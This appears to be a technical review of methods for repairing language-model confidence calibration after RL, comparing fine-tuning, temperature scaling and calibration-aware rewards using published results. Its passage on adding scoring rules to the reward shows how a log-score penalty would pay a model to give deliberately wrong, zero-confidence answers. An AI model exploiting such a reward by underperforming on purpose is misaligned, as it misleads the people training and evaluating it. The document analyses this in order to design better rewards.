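Training only the model's stated confidence can still change how it reasons, because the model uses the same weights to reason and to judge its answers. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, fine-tuned four reasoning models to state their confidence partway through a solution, with a loss that covered only the confidence number. The models' reasoning became 10% to 19% shorter on average, while accuracy didn't change significantly. This training wouldn't repair calibration,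 because the targets came from the models' own token probabilities, with no check on correctness. A developer could avoid changing the reasoning by putting the self-evaluation in a small set of added weights and switching them off while the model works on the answer.

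## What does the repair cost in task performance?

In tests by Xie and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning mostly improved performance on the tasks it covered, raising Qwen3-4B's average accuracy across seven tasks from 78.2% to 82.0%. However, accuracy on trivia answered from memory fell by 1.7 percentage points. The researchers didn't test any tasks outside the training set, where studies of forgetting suggest that losses could be larger. Measured accuracy also depends on how the software picks an answer from the model's probabilities, so a calibrated model can look less accurate than an overconfident one that knows just as much.

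### Sampling from a calibrated model

Suppose a type of question has two possible answers, and the one the model prefers is right 70% of the time. A calibrated model gives that answer a probability of 0.7. If it samples its answer, it outputs the preferred answer 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If it always outputs the preferred answer, its accuracy is 70%.

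Both models prefer the same answer, but the model sharpened by RL gives it a probability of 0.99 and so produces it more often when answers are sampled. With sampling, that model is right 69.6% of the time, 11.6 percentage points more than the calibrated model. The table shows how this gap shrinks with other ways of choosing an answer.

| How the software chooses | Sharpened model (0.99) | Calibrated model (0.70) |
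|---|---|---|
| One sample at temperature 1 | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| One sample at temperature 0.6 | 70.0% | 62.2% |
| Most common of nine samples | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Most likely answer | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Xie and colleagues suggest that the developer train the model to have calibrated probabilities and that the operator lower the temperature when accuracy matters more than variety. The confidence score then has to come from the probabilities before the temperature is lowered, because a temperature of 0.6 would raise a preferred answer's probability of 0.70 to 0.80.

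Choosing the most likely text works best for short answers with fixed wording. If a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.40, "Paris" 0.35 and "It's Paris" 0.25, the most likely text is "Lyon", but the most likely answer is Paris, with a total probability of 0.60. For answers that follow a long chain of reasoning, the operator would have to lower the temperature or take a vote among several samples, and voting multiplies the computation.

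### Does fine-tuning have to lower the reward?

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, offer a proof that fine-tuning after RL lowers the reward that RL achieved. They write J(π) for the average reward of answers sampled from a model π, and they make two assumptions:

- RL has brought the model, π_RL, to a local maximum of J.
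- Fine-tuning then moves the model by an average KL divergence D(π_SFT‖π_RL) of at least a and at most A, where a is greater than zero.

From the first assumption they conclude that, for some positive λ, every model π within that range satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π_RL) − λ D(π‖π_RL)

The fine-tuned model is at least a away from the RL model, so its average reward must be lower by at least λa.

The inequality is the weak point because it relies on the assumption that every move away from the RL model lowers the reward. Some moves can leave the reward unchanged, even at a local maximum. For example, if a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", shifting probability from one to the other changes the KL divergence but not the reward.

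The theorem's assumptions can't all hold for a model that could represent any distribution. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answers. Any model at a finite KL divergence from it also gives only those answers, so it earns the same reward. The theorem therefore needs a model that can't reach the best policy. Real networks probably can't, but someone would still have to show that the inequality holds for them.

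A weaker but more useful result in the same paper is that if fine-tuning moves the model by an average KL divergence of at most B, and rewards lie between −R and R, the average reward can't rise by more than R√(2B). The same inequality limits how far it can fall. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a divergence of 0.02 could lower the average reward by at most 0.2, or ten percentage points of accuracy.

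Niu and colleagues tested the theorem on Qwen3-0.6B and CoLA, a set of 10,657 sentences that the model judges as grammatical or not. They trained the model with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then fine-tuned it for two epochs on the dataset's labels. The average reward dropped sharply when fine-tuning began. It ended at 0.343 (about 67% accuracy), below the original model's 0.385 (about 69%).

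The researchers measured reward by sampling one answer per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. In the two-answer example, this sampling lowers a calibrated model's score by 7.8 points, so it could account for the whole gap between the fine-tuned model and the original one. Accuracy on the most likely answer would show whether the model had actually become worse at the task.

### The theorem and self-distilled data

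The theorem doesn't cover a model that trains on its own correct answers. Suppose the RL model is right 80% of the time on the training questions. Filtering out its wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives a target distribution that is right 100% of the time, at a KL divergence of −log 0.8, or 0.22, from the RL model. According to the inequality, the reward should fall, but accuracy would rise from 80% to 100% if the model reached this target. The same objection applies to any RL model that gets some of the training questions wrong.

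This gain comes from sharpening, which the repair is supposed to undo. Training on data with one correct label per question lowers the model's probability for its top answer from 0.99 back to 0.7 on the two-answer questions, and the average reward under sampling falls as the theorem predicts. But the top answer stays the same, so the operator can recover the loss by having the software pick that answer instead of sampling.

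### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the training data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-3B on math, chemistry questions and tool use. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. GRPO improved accuracy on the new task with almost no change on the unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing accuracy on those benchmarks, and the loss was largest when the new task was math.

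The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence D(π₀‖π) between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on prompts from the new task. The researchers established this mainly with a small image classifier, which they could train to convergence many times. In the classifier, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, the KL-based curve explained 71%.

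One experiment tested whether forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its existing behavior, rather than on the training method. When the classifier was fine-tuned on the correct labels closest to its existing behavior, it forgot less than it did with RL. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore preserve old skills if its targets are close enough to what the model already does.

A model's own correct answers are close in this sense. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions q that are always correct, filtering the model's samples for correctness produces the one with the lowest D(q‖π₀). The best predictor of forgetting is the reverse divergence, D(π₀‖q), and the difference matters in theory because D(π₀‖q) is infinite for any such q if the original model ever gives a wrong answer. In the classifier experiments, though, D(q‖π₀) predicted forgetting almost as well,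 explaining 93% of the variation.

RL that trained only on fresh correct answers and ignored wrong ones preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, so the protection doesn't depend on learning from mistakes. It seems to come from sampling the training answers from the current model, so that each update shifts probability among answers the model already gives.

### Fresh samples protect better than old ones

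Self-distillation usually samples its answers only once, before training, which may not be enough to preserve performance on other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on IFEval-style instructions, MMLU and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They measured the drop in accuracy on the other tasks, including a math test and two safety datasets. In one version of fine-tuning, they sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model and kept all the correct ones. In another, the answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the average drop in percentage points for the two smallest models.

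| Model | Training task | Own correct answers | 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| | MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| | Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| | MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| | Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Training models on their own answers caused much more forgetting than GRPO in every case, and more than training on a larger model's answers in half the cases. The training made two passes over a fixed set of samples. By the second pass, the samples no longer reflected what the updated model would write, and training repeatedly on the same answers makes their exact wording more likely.

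When Chen and colleagues drew new samples at the start of each epoch, the Qwen models reached the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. But repeated filtering is a problem for calibration because it sharpens the model again, as RL does. A developer could avoid this by training only the model's self-evaluation on the fresh samples, including the wrong answers.

The risk for the Qwen3-4B recipe may be smaller than these losses suggest. Chen and colleagues trained the small models with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, twenty times the rate Xie and colleagues used. Lower rates caused less forgetting but also smaller gains on the training task. But the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were trained at the same rate as Qwen3-4B, and those that learned from the 70B model's answers still lost 5.6 to 38.5 points.

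KL divergence was also a weaker predictor of forgetting here. The correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. For the small Llama model on MMLU, training on the larger model's answers produced a higher KL divergence than training on its own answers (48.4 against 39.3) but less forgetting.

If the distance a model moves does matter, a narrow repair should reduce task performance only slightly. Lowering the probability of one answer token from 0.99 to 0.7 takes a KL divergence of 0.31, and lowering it from complete certainty takes 0.36. GRPO moved the small Llama model by 2.6 on the instruction task and lowered its performance elsewhere by 1.6 points, while fine-tuning on its own answers moved it by 52.4. The divergence adds up over an answer's tokens, so most of that distance probably comes from changes in long responses that don't improve calibration.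 This fits the results for preference-tuned models, which were trained on a single letter per question and showed no consistent loss in chat comparisons.

### Accuracy on Qwen3-4B

Xie and colleagues' method is broader because it also trains the model to write worked solutions and trivia answers. The table shows the accuracy of the original model and the three versions they trained from it.

| Task | Original | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
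|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 84.4% | 89.3% | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.2% | 83.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| AG News | 85.6% | 90.4% | 88.8% | 89.5% |
| HellaSwag | 79.6% | 91.3% | 85.4% | 89.4% |
| GSM8K | 92.5% | 94.6% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 54.2% | 52.5% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| TriviaQA, with documents | 72.7% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| Average | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |

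The whole gain in average accuracy from supervised fine-tuning came from the four classification tasks, where the average rose from 82.0% to 88.7%. HellaSwag accounts for 44% of the rise in the overall average. On the three tasks with free-form answers, the average stayed at 73.1% because the gain on GSM8K offset the losses on TriviaQA. GRPO raised the free-form average to 74.0%.

This split makes sense given the training data. The datasets' labels can teach the model answers it would almost never pick, while GRPO can reward only answers the model samples. The model's own answers to the free-form questions contain no new facts.

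The drop in closed-book TriviaQA accuracy is too large to be noise. The accuracies in Xie and colleagues' ten confidence bins are consistent with a test set of about 18,000 questions, so the drop amounts to about 300 fewer correct answers. If the researchers sampled answers at test time, a model with a less sharply peaked output distribution would score lower even with the same factual knowledge. The model may also have lost some factual knowledge, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

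Xie and colleagues used classification tasks where the model only had to output a label, so their results don't show that supervised fine-tuning can match RL when the RL model reasons before answering, as it did in Yaldiz and colleagues' comparison.

### Whose solutions should the model learn from?

The source of the worked solutions made a large difference to accuracy. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the solutions that come with GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. With solutions sampled from the model itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%. The 94.6% figure comes from the run on all seven tasks, while the 83.1% figure appears to come from a run on GSM8K alone, so the runs may differ in more than the source of the solutions. The dataset's solutions are correct, so wrong answers in the training data can't explain the nine-point drop.

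*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a likely explanation. The researchers trained several models on other models' replies to general chat prompts, then tested them on four benchmarks with 200 problems each. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up. Scores on two math benchmarks, which need long reasoning, fell substantially for some pairs of models, even when the replies came from much stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

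The researchers tentatively conclude that the training pushes a model into a style of reasoning it isn't good at. A small amount of further training on the model's own earlier chat replies, unrelated to the benchmarks, usually restored most of the lost performance. This shouldn't have happened if the model had lost its mathematical ability. Models trained only on final replies, with reasoning turned off, also lost less performance when the researchers turned reasoning back on.

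*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simplified model to show how learning a style can interfere with older skills. The model is a one-token classifier with several acceptable wordings for each class. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred wording also moves the boundary between the classes, so the classifier gets some inputs wrong that it used to get right, even though every training example is correct. RL rewards all correct wordings equally, so on average it doesn't cause this shift if the wordings start out equally likely.

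The match between the training text and the model also matters in larger experiments. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B were both trained on solutions from Qwen3-32B, and forgetting was much more widespread in Gemma. The Qwen model also beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside the training data. A developer repairing calibration can get the closest match by training the model on its own text, which is the strongest argument for self-distillation in this recipe.

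### Instruction following, refusals and long tasks

Xie and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired model still follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or completes long tasks with tools. Other evidence suggests that instruction following is at risk even with self-distillation. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own outputs lowered its score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Qwen3-32B's training ended with RL, so this is a fairly direct test of fine-tuning after RL.

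Training on unfiltered samples has no effect on average, but each small batch moves the model slightly. The fixed dataset then no longer matches the model's distribution, and more training can pull the model further away. More RL seems to carry less risk. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible losses on IFEval when developers applied RL to distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

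Alibaba's developers also saw losses after fine-tuning their flagship models between two rounds of RL. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* reports lower reasoning-mode scores on AIME 2024 and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench after the fine-tuning and the final RL stage, so the fine-tuning may be only partly responsible. The developers suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened specialized skills, and they accepted the loss to make the models more versatile.

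On-policy distillation, where the student keeps producing new text during training, might avoid some of this. The evidence is mixed:

- Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found that SDFT causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.
- *Denser neq Better* reports that SDPO learns the training task faster but doesn't prevent forgetting, and that it can collapse on unfamiliar tasks.
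- Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that models trained to reason at length get worse when they learn from a copy of themselves that has seen the solution.

CaOPD, which replaces a teacher's confidence with the student's success rate, builds on SDFT and SDPO, so it could have the same problems.

The closest evidence on refusals comes from the two safety datasets in Chen and colleagues' tests. Their main results average these with the other tasks, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from unsafe responses. They report chat quality separately. In one extreme case, supervised fine-tuning on Countdown reduced Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO it was 42.0%.

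Long tasks could suffer most from the repair, because small losses compound. If an agent must get 50 steps in a row right, a fall in its success rate per step from 99% to 98% cuts its chance of finishing from 61% to 36%. Sampling from a less sharpened model could cause a drop of that size without any forgetting. If a repaired model does worse on long tasks, developers should try a lower temperature before concluding that fine-tuning has damaged it.

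## Do other remedies work as well?

Some other remedies work as well as supervised fine-tuning, depending on what is wrong with the model's confidence. If the model already ranks its answers well, meaning it tends to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and the developer has labeled questions like the ones users will ask, rescaling the confidence scores can match fine-tuning with very little compute. When the model writes out its confidence, training for calibration during RL has produced the best results so far. Supervised fine-tuning has the clearest advantage when the model's ranking of its answers also needs to improve.

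### Rescaling with one temperature

Temperature scaling leaves the trained model alone and changes only how software converts its logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit for option i and T is the temperature, the new probability is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options and a temperature of 2.5, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.86, 0.90 becomes 0.71, and 0.50 stays the same. The most likely option never changes, so accuracy stays the same as long as the operator uses the new probabilities only as confidence scores, not to sample answers.

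Developers usually choose the temperature T by minimizing cross-entropy on labeled examples, the same loss used in supervised fine-tuning. Because they adjust one number instead of billions, there is almost no risk of memorizing the examples.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried adjusting the temperature of a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

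One such distortion is a poor ranking. When a model judges its own answer with "Yes" or "No", dividing the logits by T moves every confidence toward 0.5 but keeps them in the same order, so AUROC can't change. With more than two options, the order can shift slightly, because the result also depends on how the other options share the remaining probability. For example, a confidence of 0.55 with three rivals at 0.15 drops to 0.39 at T = 2, while a confidence of 0.51 with one rival at 0.49 stays near 0.51. But the temperature adds no information about which answers are correct, so there is no reason to expect these shifts to help.

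Fine-tuning can improve the ranking of answers by confidence because it can teach the model to recognize signs of a wrong answer that its confidence didn't previously reflect. It improved the ranking on all seven Qwen3-4B tasks.

### The questions used to fit the temperature

A temperature fitted on one kind of text may not suit another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, using the same four model families as the CFT study. They fitted every method on exam questions in one setting and on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, in the other. In both settings, they tested the methods on exam questions not used for fitting. The table averages their results over the four models.

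| Method | ECE, fitted on exam questions | Accuracy | ECE, fitted on Alpaca | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.042 | 57.8% | 0.170 | 57.8% |
| CFT | 0.241 | 66.2% | 0.183 | 54.5% |
| CALM | 0.138 | 59.2% | 0.078 | 55.0% |

Temperature scaling gave by far the best calibration with matching questions. But with Alpaca, its average error was 0.171, the same as without correction, and Llama's error rose from 0.178 to 0.251.

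CFT did much worse here than in the original study, where it reduced ECE to between 0.024 and 0.065. The two papers share several authors, and both used five epochs of training on a few thousand exam questions. The difference may come from the loss, since Jin and colleagues describe their version of CFT as having an adjustable calibration weight, which RCFT had but the original CFT lacked. RCFT also produced higher accuracy with more overconfidence. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the original study's low errors are less certain evidence for fine-tuning than they seemed.

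CALM, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, alternates between fine-tuning the model with cross-entropy and adjusting a multiplier and a shift for each token's logit to raise the entropy of predictions on held-out questions. Higher entropy means that the predictions are less concentrated, and raising it needs no labels. But entropy isn't a proper scoring rule and is highest when every option is equally likely, so it can't show when confidence has fallen far enough. The researchers chose each method's settings by searching for the lowest ECE. That search does need labels, and it probably determined where CALM stopped.

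In the Alpaca setting, CALM also lowered Mistral's accuracy on the exam questions from 59.8% to 51.6% and Llama's scores on five standard language benchmarks by an average of 5.8 points. The results for these two models varied considerably between training runs.

On open-ended questions, Jin and colleagues measured confidence by the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. When they trained on one trivia dataset and tested on another, CALM lowered the average error from the original models' 0.085 to 0.067, while the best version of CFT raised it to 0.111.

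### A different temperature for each token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that a single temperature fitted to instruction data works poorly because few tokens in an ordinary reply state a fact or an answer. The best temperature for the whole reply therefore mostly reflects the other tokens.

Their method, adaptive temperature scaling (ATS), adds one layer that takes the model's internal state as input and predicts a separate temperature for each token. The original model stays frozen, and its highest-ranked token never changes. The researchers trained the layer on instruction data unrelated to the tests. The training target was the next token in the data if the model's top choice matched it, and an even spread over the whole vocabulary otherwise.

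The table shows the ECE for three chat models.

| Test | Correction | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None | 0.298 | 0.141 | 0.228 |
| | One temperature | 0.270 | 0.093 | 0.175 |
| | ATS | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| TriviaQA | None | 0.221 | 0.272 | 0.150 |
| | One temperature | 0.187 | 0.269 | 0.065 |
| | ATS | 0.069 | 0.254 | 0.061 |
| TruthfulQA | None | 0.507 | 0.372 | 0.484 |
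| | One temperature | 0.492 | 0.313 | 0.443 |
| | ATS | 0.197 | 0.165 | 0.192 |

ATS had the lowest error in every row, although it barely helped Qwen on TriviaQA. The even-spread target accounts for much of the gain. When the researchers trained the same layer with plain cross-entropy, Llama 2 7B's ECE on MMLU was 0.226 instead of 0.125. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, but the training text contained little information about whether exam answers were correct. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations is limited by the same problem.

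Because the temperature varies from answer to answer, ATS can improve or worsen the ranking. Xie, Chen and colleagues don't report AUROC, but they report the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), which reflects both calibration and ranking. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, ATS had a slightly lower ECE than a single temperature but a worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185), which suggests that it ranked answers less well. On TruthfulQA, ATS improved Llama 2 7B's Brier score from 0.480 to 0.264, but this is still worse than the 0.218 the model would have scored if every answer had been given a confidence of 0.322, its accuracy.

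### The pretrained model as a reference

A developer without labeled questions can use the model's pretrained version as a guide, because it is often well calibrated. An earlier method, DACA, chooses the temperature that makes the post-trained model's confidence match the pretrained model's, using only questions where the two give the same answer. Both models are right equally often on those questions, so they should be equally confident. Where they disagree, the post-trained model may have learned something new, and matching the pretrained model's confidence could make it underconfident.

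Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, wanted to use the disagreements too. Their method, Dual-Align, still ends up with a single temperature, which it finds as follows:

1. It reads a provisional prediction from each layer of both models and finds the layer where the two sets of predictions start to differ most sharply.
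2. From that layer onward, it measures how evenly the support for the final answer is spread across the layers. In an overconfident model, this spread is often unusually narrow.
3. It chooses the temperature that best matches the pretrained model's confidence and its spread across layers, with more weight on the spread for questions where the models diverge sharply.

| Model | No correction | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
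|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

On MMLU, Dual-Align's ECE came close to that of the temperature fitted with labels, and for two of the models it was practically as good. Dual-Align did less well on other sizes of Qwen2.5, with an ECE of 0.094 for the 7B model and 0.092 for the 32B. A second table in the paper lists an ECE of 0.238 for the uncorrected 14B model, but that is Gemma's figure and probably a copying error.

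Luo and colleagues also report that Dual-Align beat DACA on versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO, DPO and GRPO, so the approach isn't limited to instruction-tuned models. But it requires access to the pretrained model, and that model must be well calibrated for the task. For instance, pretrained models were underconfident when they used a chain of thought on math, so they would be a poor reference there.

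### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Rescaling corrects the confidence scores after RL has made them too extreme. Another approach is to change the reward so that extreme confidence no longer pays. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. In their method, RLCR, the model writes a confidence c after its answer, and the reward is

r − (c − r)²

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so if an answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest at c = p. At p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for c = 0.6 and 0.40 for c = 1.0.

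When c = p, the average reward is p². This rises with p, so becoming more accurate still increases the model's reward.

Some proper scoring rules lack this property when added to the reward. Suppose the penalty were −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. A calibrated model with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A model that deliberately gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. The deliberate error would earn more on any question the model had less than about a 65% chance of getting right. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one.

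But RLCR may weaken the incentive to solve hard problems. A correct answer earns 2c more than a wrong answer with the same confidence c, so at 10% confidence the difference is only 0.2 instead of the usual 1. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, but differences in confidence between the answers also affect that standard deviation.

The reward can also reinforce faulty reasoning while teaching the model to lower its confidence. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, ordinary GRPO makes no update. With RLCR, a wrong answer at 20% confidence receives a reward of −0.04 and one at 80% receives −0.64, so the update makes the whole lower-confidence response more likely, including its faulty reasoning.

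### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues address this with Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which applies one reward to the reasoning and answer and another to the confidence number. The first is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness. The second is

−|c − (λg + (1 − λ)r)|

where g is the share of correct answers in the group and λ is 0.5. These are also CalibSFT's targets: 0.8 for correct answers and 0.3 for wrong ones if the model solves the question 60% of the time.

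The table shows averages over five math benchmarks for models trained with ordinary GRPO, RLCR and DCPO.

| Model | Accuracy: GRPO | RLCR | DCPO | ECE: GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 0.217 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 0.550 | 0.334 | 0.315 |

DCPO and RLCR both calibrated the models far better than GRPO did, and to nearly the same degree. DCPO's main advantage is accuracy. RLCR lowered the accuracy of the second and third models by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the size of the drop depends on the baseline, because the GRPO model's accuracy was 60.4% with an ordinary prompt and 57.4% when the prompt also asked the model to state its confidence. With RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell most on AIME 2024, one of the hardest benchmarks,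 and did not fall on the easier MATH-500. This pattern fits the weaker incentive on hard problems, though AIME 2024 has only 30 questions.

DCPO's confidence reward uses absolute error. Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence equals the success rate, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, which absolute error is not. Suppose the model solves a question 60% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A stated confidence of 0.8 misses the target by 0.20 on average, while 0.6 misses it by 0.24, so the best confidence is 0.8. At a success rate of 40%, the best confidence is 0.2. With squared error, the best confidence would equal the success rate in both cases.

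The trained models don't show this flaw clearly. DCPO produced a wide range of confidence scores, while RLCR's scores bunched at the extremes. The two formulas predict the opposite. Training lasted only about 120 steps, so probably neither model was close to its optimum.

The paper also contains two tests of correcting confidence after RL. In the first, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict a GRPO model's success rate from its token probabilities. The classifier did worse than the raw token probabilities on both ECE (0.271 vs. 0.248) and AUROC (0.575 vs. 0.749). The researchers conclude that such corrections aren't enough, but the classifier was a weak baseline, since a simple rescaling would have kept the higher AUROC.

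The second test is closer to fine-tuning after RL. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers trained the finished GRPO model for another 80 steps on the Brier score alone. This is probably the run that their comparison of variants lists as lacking on-policy training. That run had an accuracy of 56.3% and an ECE of 0.223, compared with 60.8% and 0.128 for DCPO. If they are the same run, the result is evidence that calibration is easier to learn during RL than afterward, at least when the model states its confidence and is trained with an RL loss.

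### Training the ranking directly

Wang and colleagues change RL to fix the ranking and leave calibration aside. Instead of increasing the average margin between correct and wrong answers, as GRPO does, their method, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), minimizes

log(1 + exp(−m/τ))

for each pair, where m is the margin and τ is a constant of about 0.5. Once a pair has a large positive margin, increasing it further barely lowers the loss, so training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. With τ = 0.5, a pair with a margin of −0.3 gets about 4.5 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 0.9. GRPO would weight them equally.

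CAPO also filters out some answers that could distort training. It drops correct answers to which the original model assigns very low probability, on the theory that they are lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which the model assigns very high probability, because they may contain mostly sound reasoning. Without this filter, training became unstable and accuracy stalled.

On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one to the same question 79% of the time when trained with CAPO and 54% when trained with GRPO. CAPO's accuracy was about the same as GRPO's or better. Using confidence to choose among several answers to each problem from AIME 2024 and 2025 gave an accuracy of 38.3% with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO, a difference of about three problems out of 60.

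CAPO's scores aren't probabilities, so a developer who wanted calibrated confidence would still have to map them to accuracy using labeled examples. This rescaling would complement CAPO, because it can correct the scores' values but not their order.

### Supervised fine-tuning before RL

The reward-based methods can reinforce only the confidence scores that the model samples. Suppose a model writes a confidence of 60% once in a thousand responses. A group of eight responses would then contain that number less than 1% of the time, so a reward that favors 60% would rarely have any effect. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* makes this argument for supervised fine-tuning before RL. Its method, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence scores, which RL can then refine.

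The two stages also correct different errors. A model might answer a question correctly 60% of the time without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. CalibSFT's targets would then teach it to write 0.8 in 60% of its responses and 0.3 in the rest. These numbers average 0.6, but answers marked 0.8 and answers marked 0.3 would both be correct 60% of the time, so the ECE would be 0.24. An RL stage with a squared-error reward would push both numbers toward 0.6, because it scores each number the model writes.

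With this order, a developer who starts with a finished model has to run RL again. Supervised fine-tuning after RL takes less compute and can use the same kind of data.

### Can supervised training repair stated confidence?

Supervised training can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate, but only if the training targets come from checking the model's answers. CaOPD, which trains on the student's own success rate, reduced the error in stated confidence in every test without eliminating it.

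The repair may not transfer to new kinds of questions. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers per question and used the answers' correctness as labels. They read the prediction from an added output, since having the model write a percentage showed no major gains in early experiments. After training on TriviaQA, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.864. On LAMBADA, a passage-completion task, its predictions were far too low and the AUROC was only 0.606. Training on four kinds of tasks, including LAMBADA, raised the LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853. Developers should therefore include every important kind of question in the fine-tuning data.

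The wording of the confidence prompt also affects calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models rate an answer too highly when the prompt presents it as their own. Presenting the answer as someone else's might therefore reduce overconfidence without any training. The finding is also a reason to keep the same wording in training and in use, since a model fine-tuned to judge answers with one kind of prompt might not be calibrated with the other.

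Kadavath and colleagues found another improvement that needs no training. Before asking a model to judge an answer, they showed it five of its own sampled answers to the same question. This clearly improved its judgments on short-answer tasks such as trivia and arithmetic, but helped less with code and long math solutions. Generating five samples per question takes little compute when the answers are short.

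### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it can repair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | Labeled questions like those in use | Probabilities that are too extreme | Doesn't improve ranking; may fail on new kinds of questions |
| Adaptive temperature | Instruction data and one added layer | Errors that vary between answers | Can make ranking worse |
| Dual-Align | Pretrained model and unlabeled questions | Same as one temperature | Needs a well-calibrated pretrained model |
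| SFT after RL | Correct labels or graded answers | Answer-token and self-evaluation confidence, and ranking | Can damage other skills |
| RLCR | A new RL run with graded answers | Stated confidence and its ranking | Lower accuracy on hard problems |
| DCPO | A new RL run with graded answers | Stated confidence and its ranking | Reward isn't a proper scoring rule |
| CAPO | A new RL run with graded answers | Ranking of answers to the same question | Scores aren't probabilities |
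| CalibSFT | Graded answers, before an RL run | Stated confidence | Comes too early for a finished model |
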